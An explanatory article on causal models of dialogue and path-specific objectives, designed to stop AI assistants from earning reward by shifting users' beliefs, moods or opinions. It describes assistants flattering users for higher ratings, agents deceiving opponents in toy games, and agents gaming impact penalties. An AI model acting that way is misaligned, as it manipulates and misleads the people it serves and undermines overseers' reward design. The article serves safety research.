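# Representing a user's beliefs, preferences and emotions in causal models of dialogue

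## Causal graphs of a conversation and objectives that ignore some paths

A causal model of dialogue is a diagram, usually with equations, of what affects what when a person talks with an AI assistant. Its variables include the assistant's message, the person's reply and the person's rating. They also include the user state, which is the person's beliefs, preferences and emotions at that moment. Nobody can see the user state directly.

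AI safety researchers draw causal graphs of conversations because a common method of training assistants uses human ratings as the reward, which makes highly rated kinds of message more frequent. A message can raise its rating by helping the person or by changing the person. Ward, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a credible-sounding summary that earns good feedback although it misses key points. They worry more about a system that earns approval by influencing the user's preferences and mood. One proposed remedy is the path-specific objective, a training objective that credits a message only for effects that travel along permitted paths in the graph. Which effects it credits therefore depends a good deal on how the graph represents the user's mind.

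### One turn as a graph

Each node in a causal graph stands for a variable, and each arrow marks a direct cause. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, explain the arrows by what would happen after intervening on a variable. Turning the sprinkler on today would change how green the grass is tomorrow, but making the grass green tomorrow would not affect the sprinkler today, so the arrow runs only from the sprinkler to the grass. The arrows never form a loop.

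Now take a user who has drafted a plan for opening a café and asks an assistant to look it over. The assistant can send a candid message, which points out the faults and repairs them, or a flattering one, which praises the draft and repairs little. The graph for this turn is small:

```
message --> W (quality of the plan the user gets) --> rating
message --> B (user's overconfidence in the plan) --> rating
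message --> E (lift in the user's mood)           --> rating
B, E    --> user's reply
```

W, B and E are mediators, nodes through which the message affects the rating. Only B and E belong to the user state, although the arrow from W to the rating leaves out a mental step, since the user has to notice that a plan is good before rewarding it.

Suppose the rating is the sum W + B + E. The candid message gives W = 6, B = 0 and E = 0, for a rating of 6. The flattering message gives W = 4, B = 1 and E = 3, for a rating of 8. Training on ratings therefore favours the flattering message, even though it leaves the user with a worse plan.

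The figures are only illustrative, but experiments support the arrows. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In the paper's 2025 preprint, participants rated the flattering model's answers about 9% higher in quality than a non-flattering model's, both in hypothetical cases and in live chats. Different features of a message also seem to affect different parts of the user state, which is some reason to keep B and E separate. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, traced the effect of flattering chatbots on people's certainty to a one-sided presentation of facts, and the effect on their enjoyment to validation.

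Flattery pleases users only up to a point, though. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), perceived quality rose as replies went from critical to neutral or affirmative, then fell once they became openly sycophantic. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, assigned nearly 400 people to four versions of one model that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user pushed a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was 81.9% accurate, against 59.6% for the model without special instructions. Participants nevertheless found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying. The two versions told to flatter did no better with users than the ordinary model, which was already fairly sycophantic. The quality of participants' finished writing did not differ detectably between versions. The two-point drop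 in plan quality from flattery in the café example is thus an assumption about a case where candour matters, not a typical loss.

### Interventions and counterfactual values

Observing a variable's value is different from setting it. Hammond and colleagues suppose that a sprinkler runs 30% of the time, that the grass always turns green when it runs, and that the grass turns green 30% of the time when it does not. Someone who sees green grass should raise the probability that the sprinkler ran from 30% to about 59%. Dyeing the grass green gives no information about the sprinkler, so the probability stays at 30%. Dyeing the grass is an example of an intervention, written do(X = x), which replaces whatever normally determines X with the fixed value x and leaves every other mechanism alone.

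In chat logs, cheerful people may draw warmer messages out of an assistant and also give higher ratings, so warmth and high ratings could be correlated even if warmth had no effect on ratings. The reward an assistant gains in training by flattering users depends on the effect of do(message = flattering). Estimating that effect requires the causal graph as well as the correlations.

A counterfactual value is what a variable would have been in a particular case if something else had happened. Computing it requires a structural causal model, in which each variable is a fixed function of its direct causes and of background factors that the graph doesn't explain, such as how tired the user was. One uses what actually happened to narrow down the background factors, changes the variable in question, and recomputes everything downstream while keeping the background factors the same. For a user who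 received the flattering message and gave a rating of 8, the counterfactual rating under the candid message, with the user just as tired, is 6.

Counterfactual values can also be nested. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online. That choice affects test scores both directly and by changing attendance. A nested counterfactual is what the scores would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. These scores are never observed in a real class because they combine two possible worlds, but they isolate the part of the effect that runs through attendance.

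The general method for isolating paths comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first presented in 2001. In one of its examples, a drug causes headaches, patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin may change how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know how the drug would perform without this side effect. The right comparison removes the drug's effect on headaches but leaves headaches from other causes, and the aspirin people take for them, unchanged. Setting every patient's headache to zero gives the wrong answer because it removes those other headaches too.

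The two procedures can give completely different results. Pearl considers a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. If a doctor fixes the aspirin at some positive dose, the drug works. If the aspirin stays at what the patient takes without the drug, which is none, the drug does nothing. Similarly, in a conversation, fixing every user's mood at a single value describes a population that does not exist, while switching off the path from message to mood leaves each user's mood as it would have been anyway.

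### Incentives in a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram adds a goal to the graph by dividing the nodes into three kinds. The system chooses the values of decision nodes to maximise the expected sum of the utility nodes, and ordinary nodes represent the rest of the world. Arrows into a decision node show what the system can observe before it chooses. In the café conversation, the message is the decision and the rating is the utility. A policy is a rule for picking the message given what the assistant observes. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility, which in this conversation is flattery.

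In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams to define the instrumental control incentive, an agent's incentive to influence a variable because doing so changes the agent's reward. There is such an incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, expected utility changes when X takes the value it would have had under some other decision and everything else still responds to the actual decision. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe this more intuitively, as if the system had two copies of its decision. The first copy acts on the world only through X, and the second acts in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy makes a difference to utility.

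In the café example, the optimal message is the flattering one, with a rating of 8. If the user's mood alone responds as though the message had been candid, the rating becomes 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. The same change gives 4 + 0 + 3 = 7 for the user's overconfidence and 6 + 1 + 3 = 10 for the quality of the plan. All three results differ from 8, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on each variable. The incentive on plan quality is welcome, because designers want an assistant to gain by improving the plan.

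Usually nobody knows the numbers, but the graph alone can show which variables the system could have an incentive to control. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows, runs from the decision to a utility node through X. Mood and overconfidence meet this condition. The user's reply does not, because the message affects the reply but no arrow leads from the reply to the rating. The user's mood at the start of the conversation doesn't meet it either. That mood may well affect the rating, but the message arrives too late to change it.

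Everitt and colleagues use the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The opinions users hold after reading the posts, unlike their original opinions, lie on a path from the system's decision to its reward. They suggest that such a system might recommend posts that stir strong emotions because emotional users' clicks are easier to predict.

If a path runs through X, the graph admits an incentive, meaning that the incentive exists for some choice of functions along the arrows, but not necessarily for the functions that hold in reality. The test also doesn't measure how strong the incentive is. It treats mood and overconfidence alike, although in the example mood is worth three points to the assistant and overconfidence only one. If the graph is right and no path runs through X, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers. This single-decision test is not enough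 for conversations of several turns, in which the user state changes and later messages respond to it.

### The path-specific objective

If an unwanted incentive depends on a causal path, one can try to remove that path from the reward calculation. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this for "delicate" state, the parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. When the method is applied to a user's mind, the delicate variables are the protected nodes, and training computes their influence on reward as if the assistant had taken a default action.

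The designer chooses the set of protected nodes, Z (a complicated ethical decision, as Farquhar and colleagues admit), and a baseline action, written ā. If the interaction continues, the designer also assumes a policy for later actions. The score of an action a is then

R(a, Z(ā))

that is, the utility under action a with the protected variables set to the values they would take under the baseline action. Strictly speaking, the path-specific objective is this quantity minus the utility of the baseline itself. That subtraction is the same for every action, so it never changes which one wins.

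The calculation is like running a model of the user twice. In the first run, the model receives the baseline message, and the designer records the resulting B and E. In the second, it receives the message under evaluation. W changes with that message as usual, but the recorded values of B and E replace the new ones in the rating. Training uses this calculated rating as the assistant's reward, whatever the user's actual rating was.

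In the café example the protected nodes are B and E, and the baseline is the candid message, which leaves both at zero.

| Message | W | B | E | Actual rating | Score with B and E protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 + 0 + 0 = 6 |
| Flattering | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 |

Candour now wins by 6 to 4, or by 0 to −2 when the scores are measured as differences from the baseline. Another baseline would have shifted both scores by the same amount because the rating is a plain sum. When the nodes interact, however, the choice of baseline can change the winner.

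Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised the idea before it had its present name, building on a suggestion by Chris Olah. The method samples two actions, one that affects only the channel to be ignored and one that affects everything else, and scores the second. In Taylor's example, a computer program determines the system's reward. If the ignored channel is the program's source code, the system gains nothing by rewriting it. In Taylor's version, the action behind the ignored channel comes from the system's own behaviour instead of a fixed baseline, so an optimal policy has to be a best response to itself. Everitt and colleagues similarly proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions.

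There is a practical snag, which is that nobody ever observes the 4 in the table. Users who get the flattering message give it an 8, and the 4 belongs to a hypothetical person who read the flattery and was not moved by it. For a single step in which no hidden common causes confuse the picture, Pearl derives a formula that needs only ordinary data. Write x for the message under evaluation, x* for the baseline and z for a combination of values of the protected nodes:

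direct effect = Σ over z of [ E(R | x, z) − E(R | x*, z) ] × P(z | x*)

The formula compares the average ratings of the two messages among users with the same overconfidence and mood, then weights each comparison by how common those values are under the baseline. With the café numbers, the only z that occurs under the baseline is B = 0 and E = 0, and the formula gives 4 − 6 = −2, as it should. But estimating the 4 requires ratings from users who received flattery and whose B and E both stayed at 0. If flattery changes B or E in every user, there are no such ratings, and the designer has to rely on a model's extrapolation. Someone also has to measure B and E. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone cannot identify these effects beyond a single step. A simulator can compute them, and further assumptions can sometimes replace the simulator.

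### Influence that earns no credit

The path-specific objective stops rewarding the assistant for influencing the user, but it doesn't change how a message affects the user. A user who receives the flattering message is still three points happier and one point too sure of the plan, and still gives it an 8. The candid message earns the higher reward because the extra points no longer count.

Farquhar and colleagues show the difference in a toy world where an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective that protects the person's position takes the long way and earns 1. Its reward calculation holds the person's position at its present value, so pushing never clears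 the path. The researchers then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting randomly at each step. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident, then took the short way and earned 10. The objective does not penalize the accident or prevent the agent from benefiting from it.

Something similar can happen with the café plan. A third message might produce a better plan, with W = 7, but its delivery might also raise B to 1 and E to 3. With B and E protected, this message scores 7 and beats the candid message. The user gets the best plan on offer but is also left elated and overconfident. The elation was a side effect of the message and added nothing to the assistant's score.

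An impact measure would treat this message differently, because it penalises a system for changing the user relative to some baseline. Ward and colleagues write that "impact measures try not to influence, while path-specific objectives don't try to influence". With a penalty of two points for every point of change in B or E, the third message drops from a rating of 11 to a score of 3. The candid message then scores highest, at 6, and the user misses out on the better plan. Ward and colleagues also point out that the penalty gives a system an incentive to keep users as they are, for instance by discouraging new interests. A path-specific objective does not create this incentive.

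Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses the term "impact incentive" for a tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence helps to earn utility or is a side effect. Cutting the path from a protected node to the reward removes the instrumental control incentive on that node, but an impact incentive can remain. How much harm it does depends on the node's stability, meaning how unlikely it is that actions not aimed at the node will damage it. Farquhar and colleagues tested a path-specific objective in a simulated recommender whose users were designed to grow more interested in whatever they saw. Compared with ordinary training, the objective slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift.

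Cutting a path also has a drawback, because it removes the reward for good influence along that path as well as bad. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested the method on two small games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. In a war game, a player who is usually strong but sometimes weak chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent sees the choice and decides whether to attack. Ordinary training produces a player that always defends, which deceives the opponent whenever the player is weak. When the arrow from the player's move to the opponent's decision is cut during training, the only reward left is a small one for the move that suits the player's real strength, so the weak player honestly retreats.

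In their other game, one player reports a number and another bets on it. The reporting player earns reward only through the bet, and in a tenth of rounds a misleading report earns more reward than a true one. Cutting the arrow again removed the deception, but it also removed every reason to report anything, so the agent learned nothing. An alternative method, shielding, checks each candidate policy for deception and keeps a known safe policy until it finds a better non-deceptive one. The agent trained with shielding did learn to report honestly.

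The café assistant avoids this problem because its useful work has a separate path, through W, that includes neither protected node. Much of what people want from an assistant has no such path. Explaining why a plan will fail, for example, works by changing what the user believes. If a designer protected all of a user's beliefs, a tutoring assistant would, like the reporting player, have nothing to gain from a true answer.

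## Deciding which user variables to protect

Before training an assistant with a path-specific objective, a designer has to decide which variables in the user state may earn reward. Farquhar and colleagues suggest considering three properties. A variable is subtle if it is hard to write a reward for, manipulable if deliberate influence on it easily does harm, and stable if influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. Delicate state is both subtle and manipulable, which is why a designer would protect it. Protection does not prevent side effects, so it does more good when the variable is stable.

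Farquhar and colleagues compare a variable that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Nobody can prove that a part of a person's mind is like this. One harmful side effect disproves stability, but the absence of one may only mean that the assistant hasn't yet stumbled on the right spots. They also imagine a user for whom the most interesting content is also the content that would radicalise them. A recommender with no incentive to change that user's politics would still change them by picking interesting content.

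### Why some states of mind are hard to reward

If designers could specify which states of mind are good, they could reward those directly, without using counterfactuals. Farquhar and colleagues list five obstacles to this. The one that applies most clearly to users is that there may be no way to rank the states. For political views, there may be no defensible ranking, or it may be unethical to build one into a product. In other cases a ranking exists but is too vague to trust a designer to apply it. Most people would agree that the café owner should be neither cocky nor paralysed by doubt, but few would want a software company to set the right amount of confidence as a number.

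A reward can also be unenforceable. In the standard example, a machine can alter the device that computes its reward, and the altered device may no longer penalize the change. Similarly, if months of praise lower the standards of a user who rates their own assistant, the user's ratings will not reflect that decline.

Legal and structural reasons for protecting a variable apply to fewer mental states. The law may forbid a reward, as it might forbid rewarding a trading system for moving a market price. Designers may also leave a variable out of the reward to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without considering the political consequences. Voters' opinions are a reasonable candidate for this protection, since elections work less well if the systems that inform voters are also rewarded for what voters conclude.

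### Five variables put to the test

| Variable | Subtle? | Manipulable? | Stable? | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinion | Yes, no agreed ranking | Yes | Only moderately | Protect |
| Knowledge of a school subject | No, tests measure it | Rarely | Mostly | Leave open |
| Trust in the assistant | Yes, the right level depends on accuracy | Yes | Doubtful | Protect |
| Mood | Yes, no mood suits every occasion | Yes | No | Usually protect |
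| Satisfaction with the service | Easy to measure, hard to interpret | Yes | Doubtful | Leave open, protect some of its causes |

Political opinion is the hardest of these to judge. It can certainly be manipulated. Chatbots in election experiments moved voters' ratings of candidates by ten points on average in Canada and Poland, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*. Farquhar and colleagues guessed that it was also fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are influenced in many directions. Later experiments suggest that was optimistic. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six leading chatbots, three quarters of them about policy proposals. The chatbots had no instructions to persuade, yet about 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation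 had changed their views. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested summaries of historical events, which are even less like campaigning. Among about 1,900 people, opinions differed measurably between those who read AI summaries and those who read Wikipedia entries, as Digital Watch's *How AI training data is influencing what users believe* reports.

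Stability is about harm, though, and opinions can change without getting worse. Hewitt and colleagues compared their results with deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefings, question experts and discuss an issue in small groups. The chatbots tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls, but only the polls brought people's opinions closer together. Opinions spread out slightly after the chatbot conversations, although not significantly more than in a control group that chatted about travel.

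A pupil's knowledge of algebra is a much easier case. A test can measure it, parents want the tutor to improve it, and stray remarks seldom damage it. A tutor might drill pupils on the test answers, but a better test would fix that.

The right amount of trust in an assistant depends on how often the assistant is correct, so more trust is not better in itself. Trust is also easy to inflate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that language models may sound authoritative even when wrong because raters approve of that style. Protecting trust removes fairly little of the reward for a sound answer. The answer still earns reward for what a user with ordinary trust would do with it, and loses only the bonus for making the user more trusting.

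Mood responds to almost everything an assistant writes, including bad news, so it is probably the least stable of the five variables. Flattery also shifts it easily, which makes it a strong candidate for protection, except perhaps when the user came for comfort.

Unlike the other variables, satisfaction lies on every path from the message to the café user's rating, if that rating is a report of satisfaction. This includes the path through the quality of the plan, so protecting satisfaction would give the candid and flattering messages the same score. The designer has to leave satisfaction unprotected and instead protect some of the variables that affect it, such as mood. Similarly, in their simulated recommender, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but not their loyalty, on the view that a system may fairly earn loyalty through good service.

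### The cost of protecting too much

Suppose a tutor can give a pupil either a lesson or a game, and its reward is the sum of the pupil's knowledge and enjoyment afterwards. The lesson produces 7 points of knowledge and 1 of enjoyment, totalling 8. The game produces 3 of each, totalling 6. Suppose a cautious designer protects knowledge, so that the reward uses the 2 points of knowledge the pupil would have had under the baseline. The lesson then scores 2 + 1 = 3 and the game scores 2 + 3 = 5, so training teaches the tutor to choose the game. If enjoyment were not part of the reward, both would score 2 and the reward would favour neither.

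Carroll and colleagues reply to the proposal that all intentional influence by an AI system should count as manipulation. They use the example of a real kind of system that learns the best order in which to set maths exercises. This system has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive.

Changes to many user variables can either help or harm the user. Protecting such a variable removes the reward for helpful changes, but leaving it unprotected rewards harmful ones too. A designer may therefore want to split the variable, for example by protecting a pupil's political beliefs but not their knowledge of history. Beliefs may not divide so neatly, and even a clean division can fail if the two parts always change together.

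*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) uses a video game to show how protecting a variable can fail. A system picks a new player's first opponent and earns reward if the player then buys an expensive weapon. Losing to an opponent with a showy mace makes the player overrate maces, so the designer protects the player's ranking of weapons but not their knowledge of how to play. The same match also teaches the player how to use a mace, so the system never observes a player who has learned about maces without also coming to overrate them. A model that attributes the purchase to knowledge therefore fits the data as well as one that attributes it to the ranking, and a system that uses the knowledge model will keep choosing the opponent with the mace. A history tutor could have the same problem if lessons about a famine always changed pupils' politics along with their knowledge.

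Objectives that are not path-specific face the same trade-off. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight objectives for assisting people whose preferences change. All of them either risked rewarding undesirable influence or were too cautious, so someone still has to decide which influence is welcome. One of the most cautious permits only behaviour that every version of the person, influenced or not, would rate at least as highly as inaction, and in several of their examples only inaction qualifies.

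### Who draws up the list

The designer decides which variables to protect by default, because the graph and the list of protected variables have to exist before training begins. Designers also know which variables their system can estimate, and listing one it can't estimate doesn't protect users. But designers have a conflict of interest. For example, a company that sells subscriptions has a reason to leave users' attachment to its assistant off the list.

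The case for letting users decide is that one person may welcome influence that another would not. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) argues that influence may be acceptable if it is open, furthers the user's own aims and can be refused by an informed user. A pupil who signs up for algebra lessons has agreed to a change in beliefs about algebra, and a café owner could ask an assistant to talk them out of a bad plan. Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest asking people about their meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what they themselves will want or do. For instance, Facebook could ask how much time someone wants to spend on the site next month and take the answer into account. It could also ask later whether the person approves of how they have changed.

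A system that changes a user's mind can also change the user's answers about which variables to protect. In an example from a 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob objects beforehand, but once converted he wants as much conspiracy content as he can get. Asking him early helps, but it puts his earlier preferences above his later ones, and people sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

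A public rule depends on neither the company nor the user's current state of mind. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit vulnerabilities. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that the ban applies only where the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A single flattering reply about a café plan would be unlikely to qualify. DeliberationBench offers a different public standard, based on deliberative polls. Citizens who disagree about tax policy might still agree that such a poll is a fair way to change people's minds, and regulators could then look closely at chatbots that push opinion in the opposite direction from the poll. However, the polls go out of date, organisers have to choose what goes into the briefings, and the polls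 in this comparison were all American.

Different variables should probably be handled differently. Political opinion affects people other than the user, which is a good argument for a public rule. A pupil's understanding of algebra or a café owner's confidence is mostly that person's own business, so their informed request should count for more.

### What the user would have believed otherwise

A protected node needs a value to stand in for the real one. This value should be what the user would have come to believe or feel without the message being evaluated. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate it. The designer can choose a trusted default policy and simulate its effect on the user. If that is too hard, the designer can assume a rule for how the variable naturally drifts, or freeze the variable at its starting value. Farquhar and colleagues consider the default policy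 the most principled choice and see the other two as convenient approximations. All three did about equally well in the researchers' simulated recommender.

In the original café example the baseline made no difference to the winner, because the rating was a plain sum. Suppose instead that the user arrives one point overconfident, and that overconfident people mark down criticism, so that each point of B takes three points off the rating of any message that finds fault. With B and E held at their baseline values, the two scores are

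candid: 6 + B + E − 3B

flattering: 4 + B + E

The candid message scores 2 − 3B more than the alternative, so it scores higher only if B, the user's baseline overconfidence, is below two thirds of a point.

| Baseline | B | E | Candid score | Flattering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen starting value | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Assumed drift, with overconfidence fading by half | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
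| Default policy: a candid assistant | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Default policy: a flattering assistant | 1 | 3 | 7 | 8 |

Both nodes are protected in every row, yet the assistant still learns to flatter in two of them. With the frozen value, it learns to cater to the overconfidence the user started with. Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem in a therapy chatbot that evaluates its replies by a client's initial preferences. If the client starts out endorsing unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot may encourage them, even if the client would later have questioned them.

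Assumed drift allows for that kind of progress, but it gives no credit for helping someone improve faster than they would have alone. The assumption can also be wrong, or the drift itself can be undesirable, since people left to themselves sometimes become more polarised. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) approximated natural change by simulating what users would come to like if a recommender showed them random items. A conversation has no obvious equivalent, because a random reply to a question about a café would be nonsense.

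The designer of a dialogue system therefore has to choose a default message. Silence is the simplest candidate. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar control, showing some participants a blank page or an unrelated video. But people who ask a question and get no answer usually still change, because they look elsewhere or infer something from the silence.

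A neutral answer is closer to what a user expects. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) included a chatbot instructed to give balanced pros and cons and let the user decide. Such an answer suits a choice between two reasonable options. But if the café's rent exceeds any plausible income, an even list of pros and cons is misleading and leaves the baseline user too optimistic.

The remaining possibility is another adviser, such as a friend, a search engine or a reference book. This choice can change whether a message counts as having any influence. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) implies that a chatbot has a clear effect on knowledge compared with silence, but little compared with searching. The other adviser can also be biased. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that favoured one side, so their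 experiments measured what a conversation with a chatbot added to one-sided reading.

For most protected variables, a plain, accurate answer from a fixed model seems the best baseline, although the model has to be less flattering than ordinary assistants or it will reproduce the bottom row of the table. Farquhar and colleagues require that the baseline not depend on the assistant's action in any way, which rules out using the message under evaluation with the flattery edited out. An assistant that could affect its baseline would regain an incentive to influence the user through it.

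The designer also has to decide when the default begins. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studies this choice for impact penalties. In one toy world, an agent earns reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, where it would otherwise break. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the agent never acted, the vase is broken in the comparison, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty. An assistant with a similar penalty might lower it by talking users out of things it had just taught them. Starting the comparison from the latest step removes this incentive.

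Farquhar and colleagues also start their baseline from the user's current state. The drawback is that earlier flattery in the conversation becomes part of the starting point. If one careless reply leaves the café user with B = 1, using silence as the default will favour flattery in the next reply.

### How much of manipulation a protected node captures

Definitions of manipulation usually require more than a causal path. Carroll and colleagues (2023) group the possible ingredients into incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Protecting a node most directly addresses incentive, but an incentive is not sufficient for manipulation, because a system may fail to learn the behaviour that its reward favours. It is not necessary either, because a language model can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating the novels and web pages in its training data. Protecting the user's mood later on would not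 by itself remove that behaviour.

Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves its objective, but they add that researchers have no agreed way to measure this. Farquhar and colleagues use a simpler test, treating influence as intentional when the system has an incentive to exert it. Under this definition, protecting a node also removes intent. A stricter definition would require looking inside the system to see whether it was still planning around the user's mood.

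Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. *Characterizing Manipulation* treats it as probably essential to manipulation, since someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it is being persuaded. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the user can't see. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that biased writing suggestions shifted people's attitudes, often without their noticing. Protecting a node does not distinguish covert influence from open influence. An assistant that openly argues against a second café and one that plants vague fears about it get the same treatment, because both act through the user's beliefs.

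Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from undermining someone's ability to reason, whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm comes from a change in belief or behaviour that goes against the person's interests. The two are only loosely related. Across experiments with 10,101 people, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed beliefs or behaviour. A path-specific objective can only withhold reward for changes to the variables the designer judged delicate. It doesn't detect manipulative tactics or measure whether a change was bad for the user. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donor forms, where making donation the default greatly increases registrations because people rarely opt out. If the designer protected the decision to register, a system would earn no reward for changing it, whether one regards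 that change as manipulation or as a public service.

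## The user's mind as a hidden state that changes from turn to turn

A baseline such as "how the user would have felt after a candid answer" is a prediction about the user's mind, and in a conversation of several turns it has to account for how the user's mind changes from one message to the next. The usual tool for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which models an agent acting on a situation it knows only through imperfect signals. In dialogue, most of what the agent can't observe directly is in the user's mind.

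### The elements of the model

| Element | In the café conversation |
|---|---|
| State, s | The user's overconfidence and mood, together with the quality of the plan |
| Action, a | The assistant's message |
| Transition model, T(s, a, s′) | The probability that message a takes the conversation from state s to state s′ |
| Observation, o | The user's reply |
| Observation model, O(s, o) | The probability that a user in state s gives reply o |
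| Reward, R(s, a) | The rating |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the message. The state therefore has to include anything from earlier in the conversation that still matters, such as the user's lingering resentment of a curt answer ten minutes ago.

The user state is easy to confuse with the state estimate or the reply. In the café example, the user state is whether the owner is anxious or calm about the plan. The state estimate is a probability, such as 56% that the owner is anxious. It describes the system's information, not how anxious the owner is. The reply is what the owner types.

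A conversation can also change a system's estimate of the user's mind without changing the mind itself. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) distinguishes revealing an intention from revising it. Someone who asks for a restaurant in New York and then mentions being vegan has revealed an intention that was there all along, while someone who changes the request from New York to Brooklyn has revised it. A system that treats a revealed intention as a change of mind will overestimate how much its messages influence people. Language models have difficulty tracking such changes. When Tack and colleagues turned school maths problems into conversations with six reveals, revisions and changes of task, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT 5.5, since superseded, fell from 99.0% to 80.5%.

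### One update and one transition

Say the system starts with a 30% probability that the café owner is anxious. The owner's reply is hesitant. Anxious users reply hesitantly with probability 0.6 and calm users with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how well it predicts the reply:

P(anxious | hesitant) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

The assistant now sends a reassuring message. Suppose that half of anxious users stay anxious after reassurance, and that a tenth of calm users become anxious because they start to wonder why they needed it. Before the next reply arrives, the probability of anxiety is

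0.56 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.1 ≈ 0.33

If the assistant had listed the plan's risks instead, with 90% of anxious users staying anxious and 30% of calm users becoming so, the probability would have been about 0.64. If the owner hesitates again after the reassurance, another update takes the estimate from 0.33 back up to 0.59. In general, the estimate after each exchange is

new estimate of s′ = α × O(s′, o) × Σ over s of [ T(s, a, s′) × old estimate of s ]

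where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The fall from 0.56 to 0.33 came entirely from the assumed transition model, without any evidence from the owner. An assistant could also lower the estimate by changing how the owner writes. If it asked for a plain yes or no, an anxious owner might well answer without hesitating. A system that ignored the question's effect on the answer would lower its estimate from 30% to about 18%, even if the owner was as worried as before.

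### From requests to states of mind

The hidden variable in early spoken dialogue systems was what the user wanted. Some earlier statistical systems had used their own knowledge as the state, which worked badly when the speech recogniser made errors. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2013), in *Planning and Acting under Uncertainty*, first presented in 2001, made the user's intention part of the hidden state. Their example system, Maggie, was a tour guide to the Forbidden City. A visitor wanted either to see a place or to ask about its height or size. Combined with five conditions of the equipment and the channel, such as silence or noise, this gave 40 states. Maggie could act on the request, or first ask the visitor to repeat or confirm it.

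Zhang and colleagues assumed that Maggie's questions never changed what the visitor wanted. This is reasonable for a tour guide, and it makes the transition model much simpler. The assumption also rules out manipulation, because the graph has no arrow from the system's question to the user's intention.

*Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (Lison, 2013) follows earlier research in dividing the state into the user's last dialogue act, the user's current intention and the context. A dialogue act is the type of thing a person says, such as a request or a denial. The speech recogniser's output depends on the act, and the act depends on the intention and on what the system has just said. The intention can also change in response to the system's action, although a designer can specify that this is unlikely after a request for clarification.

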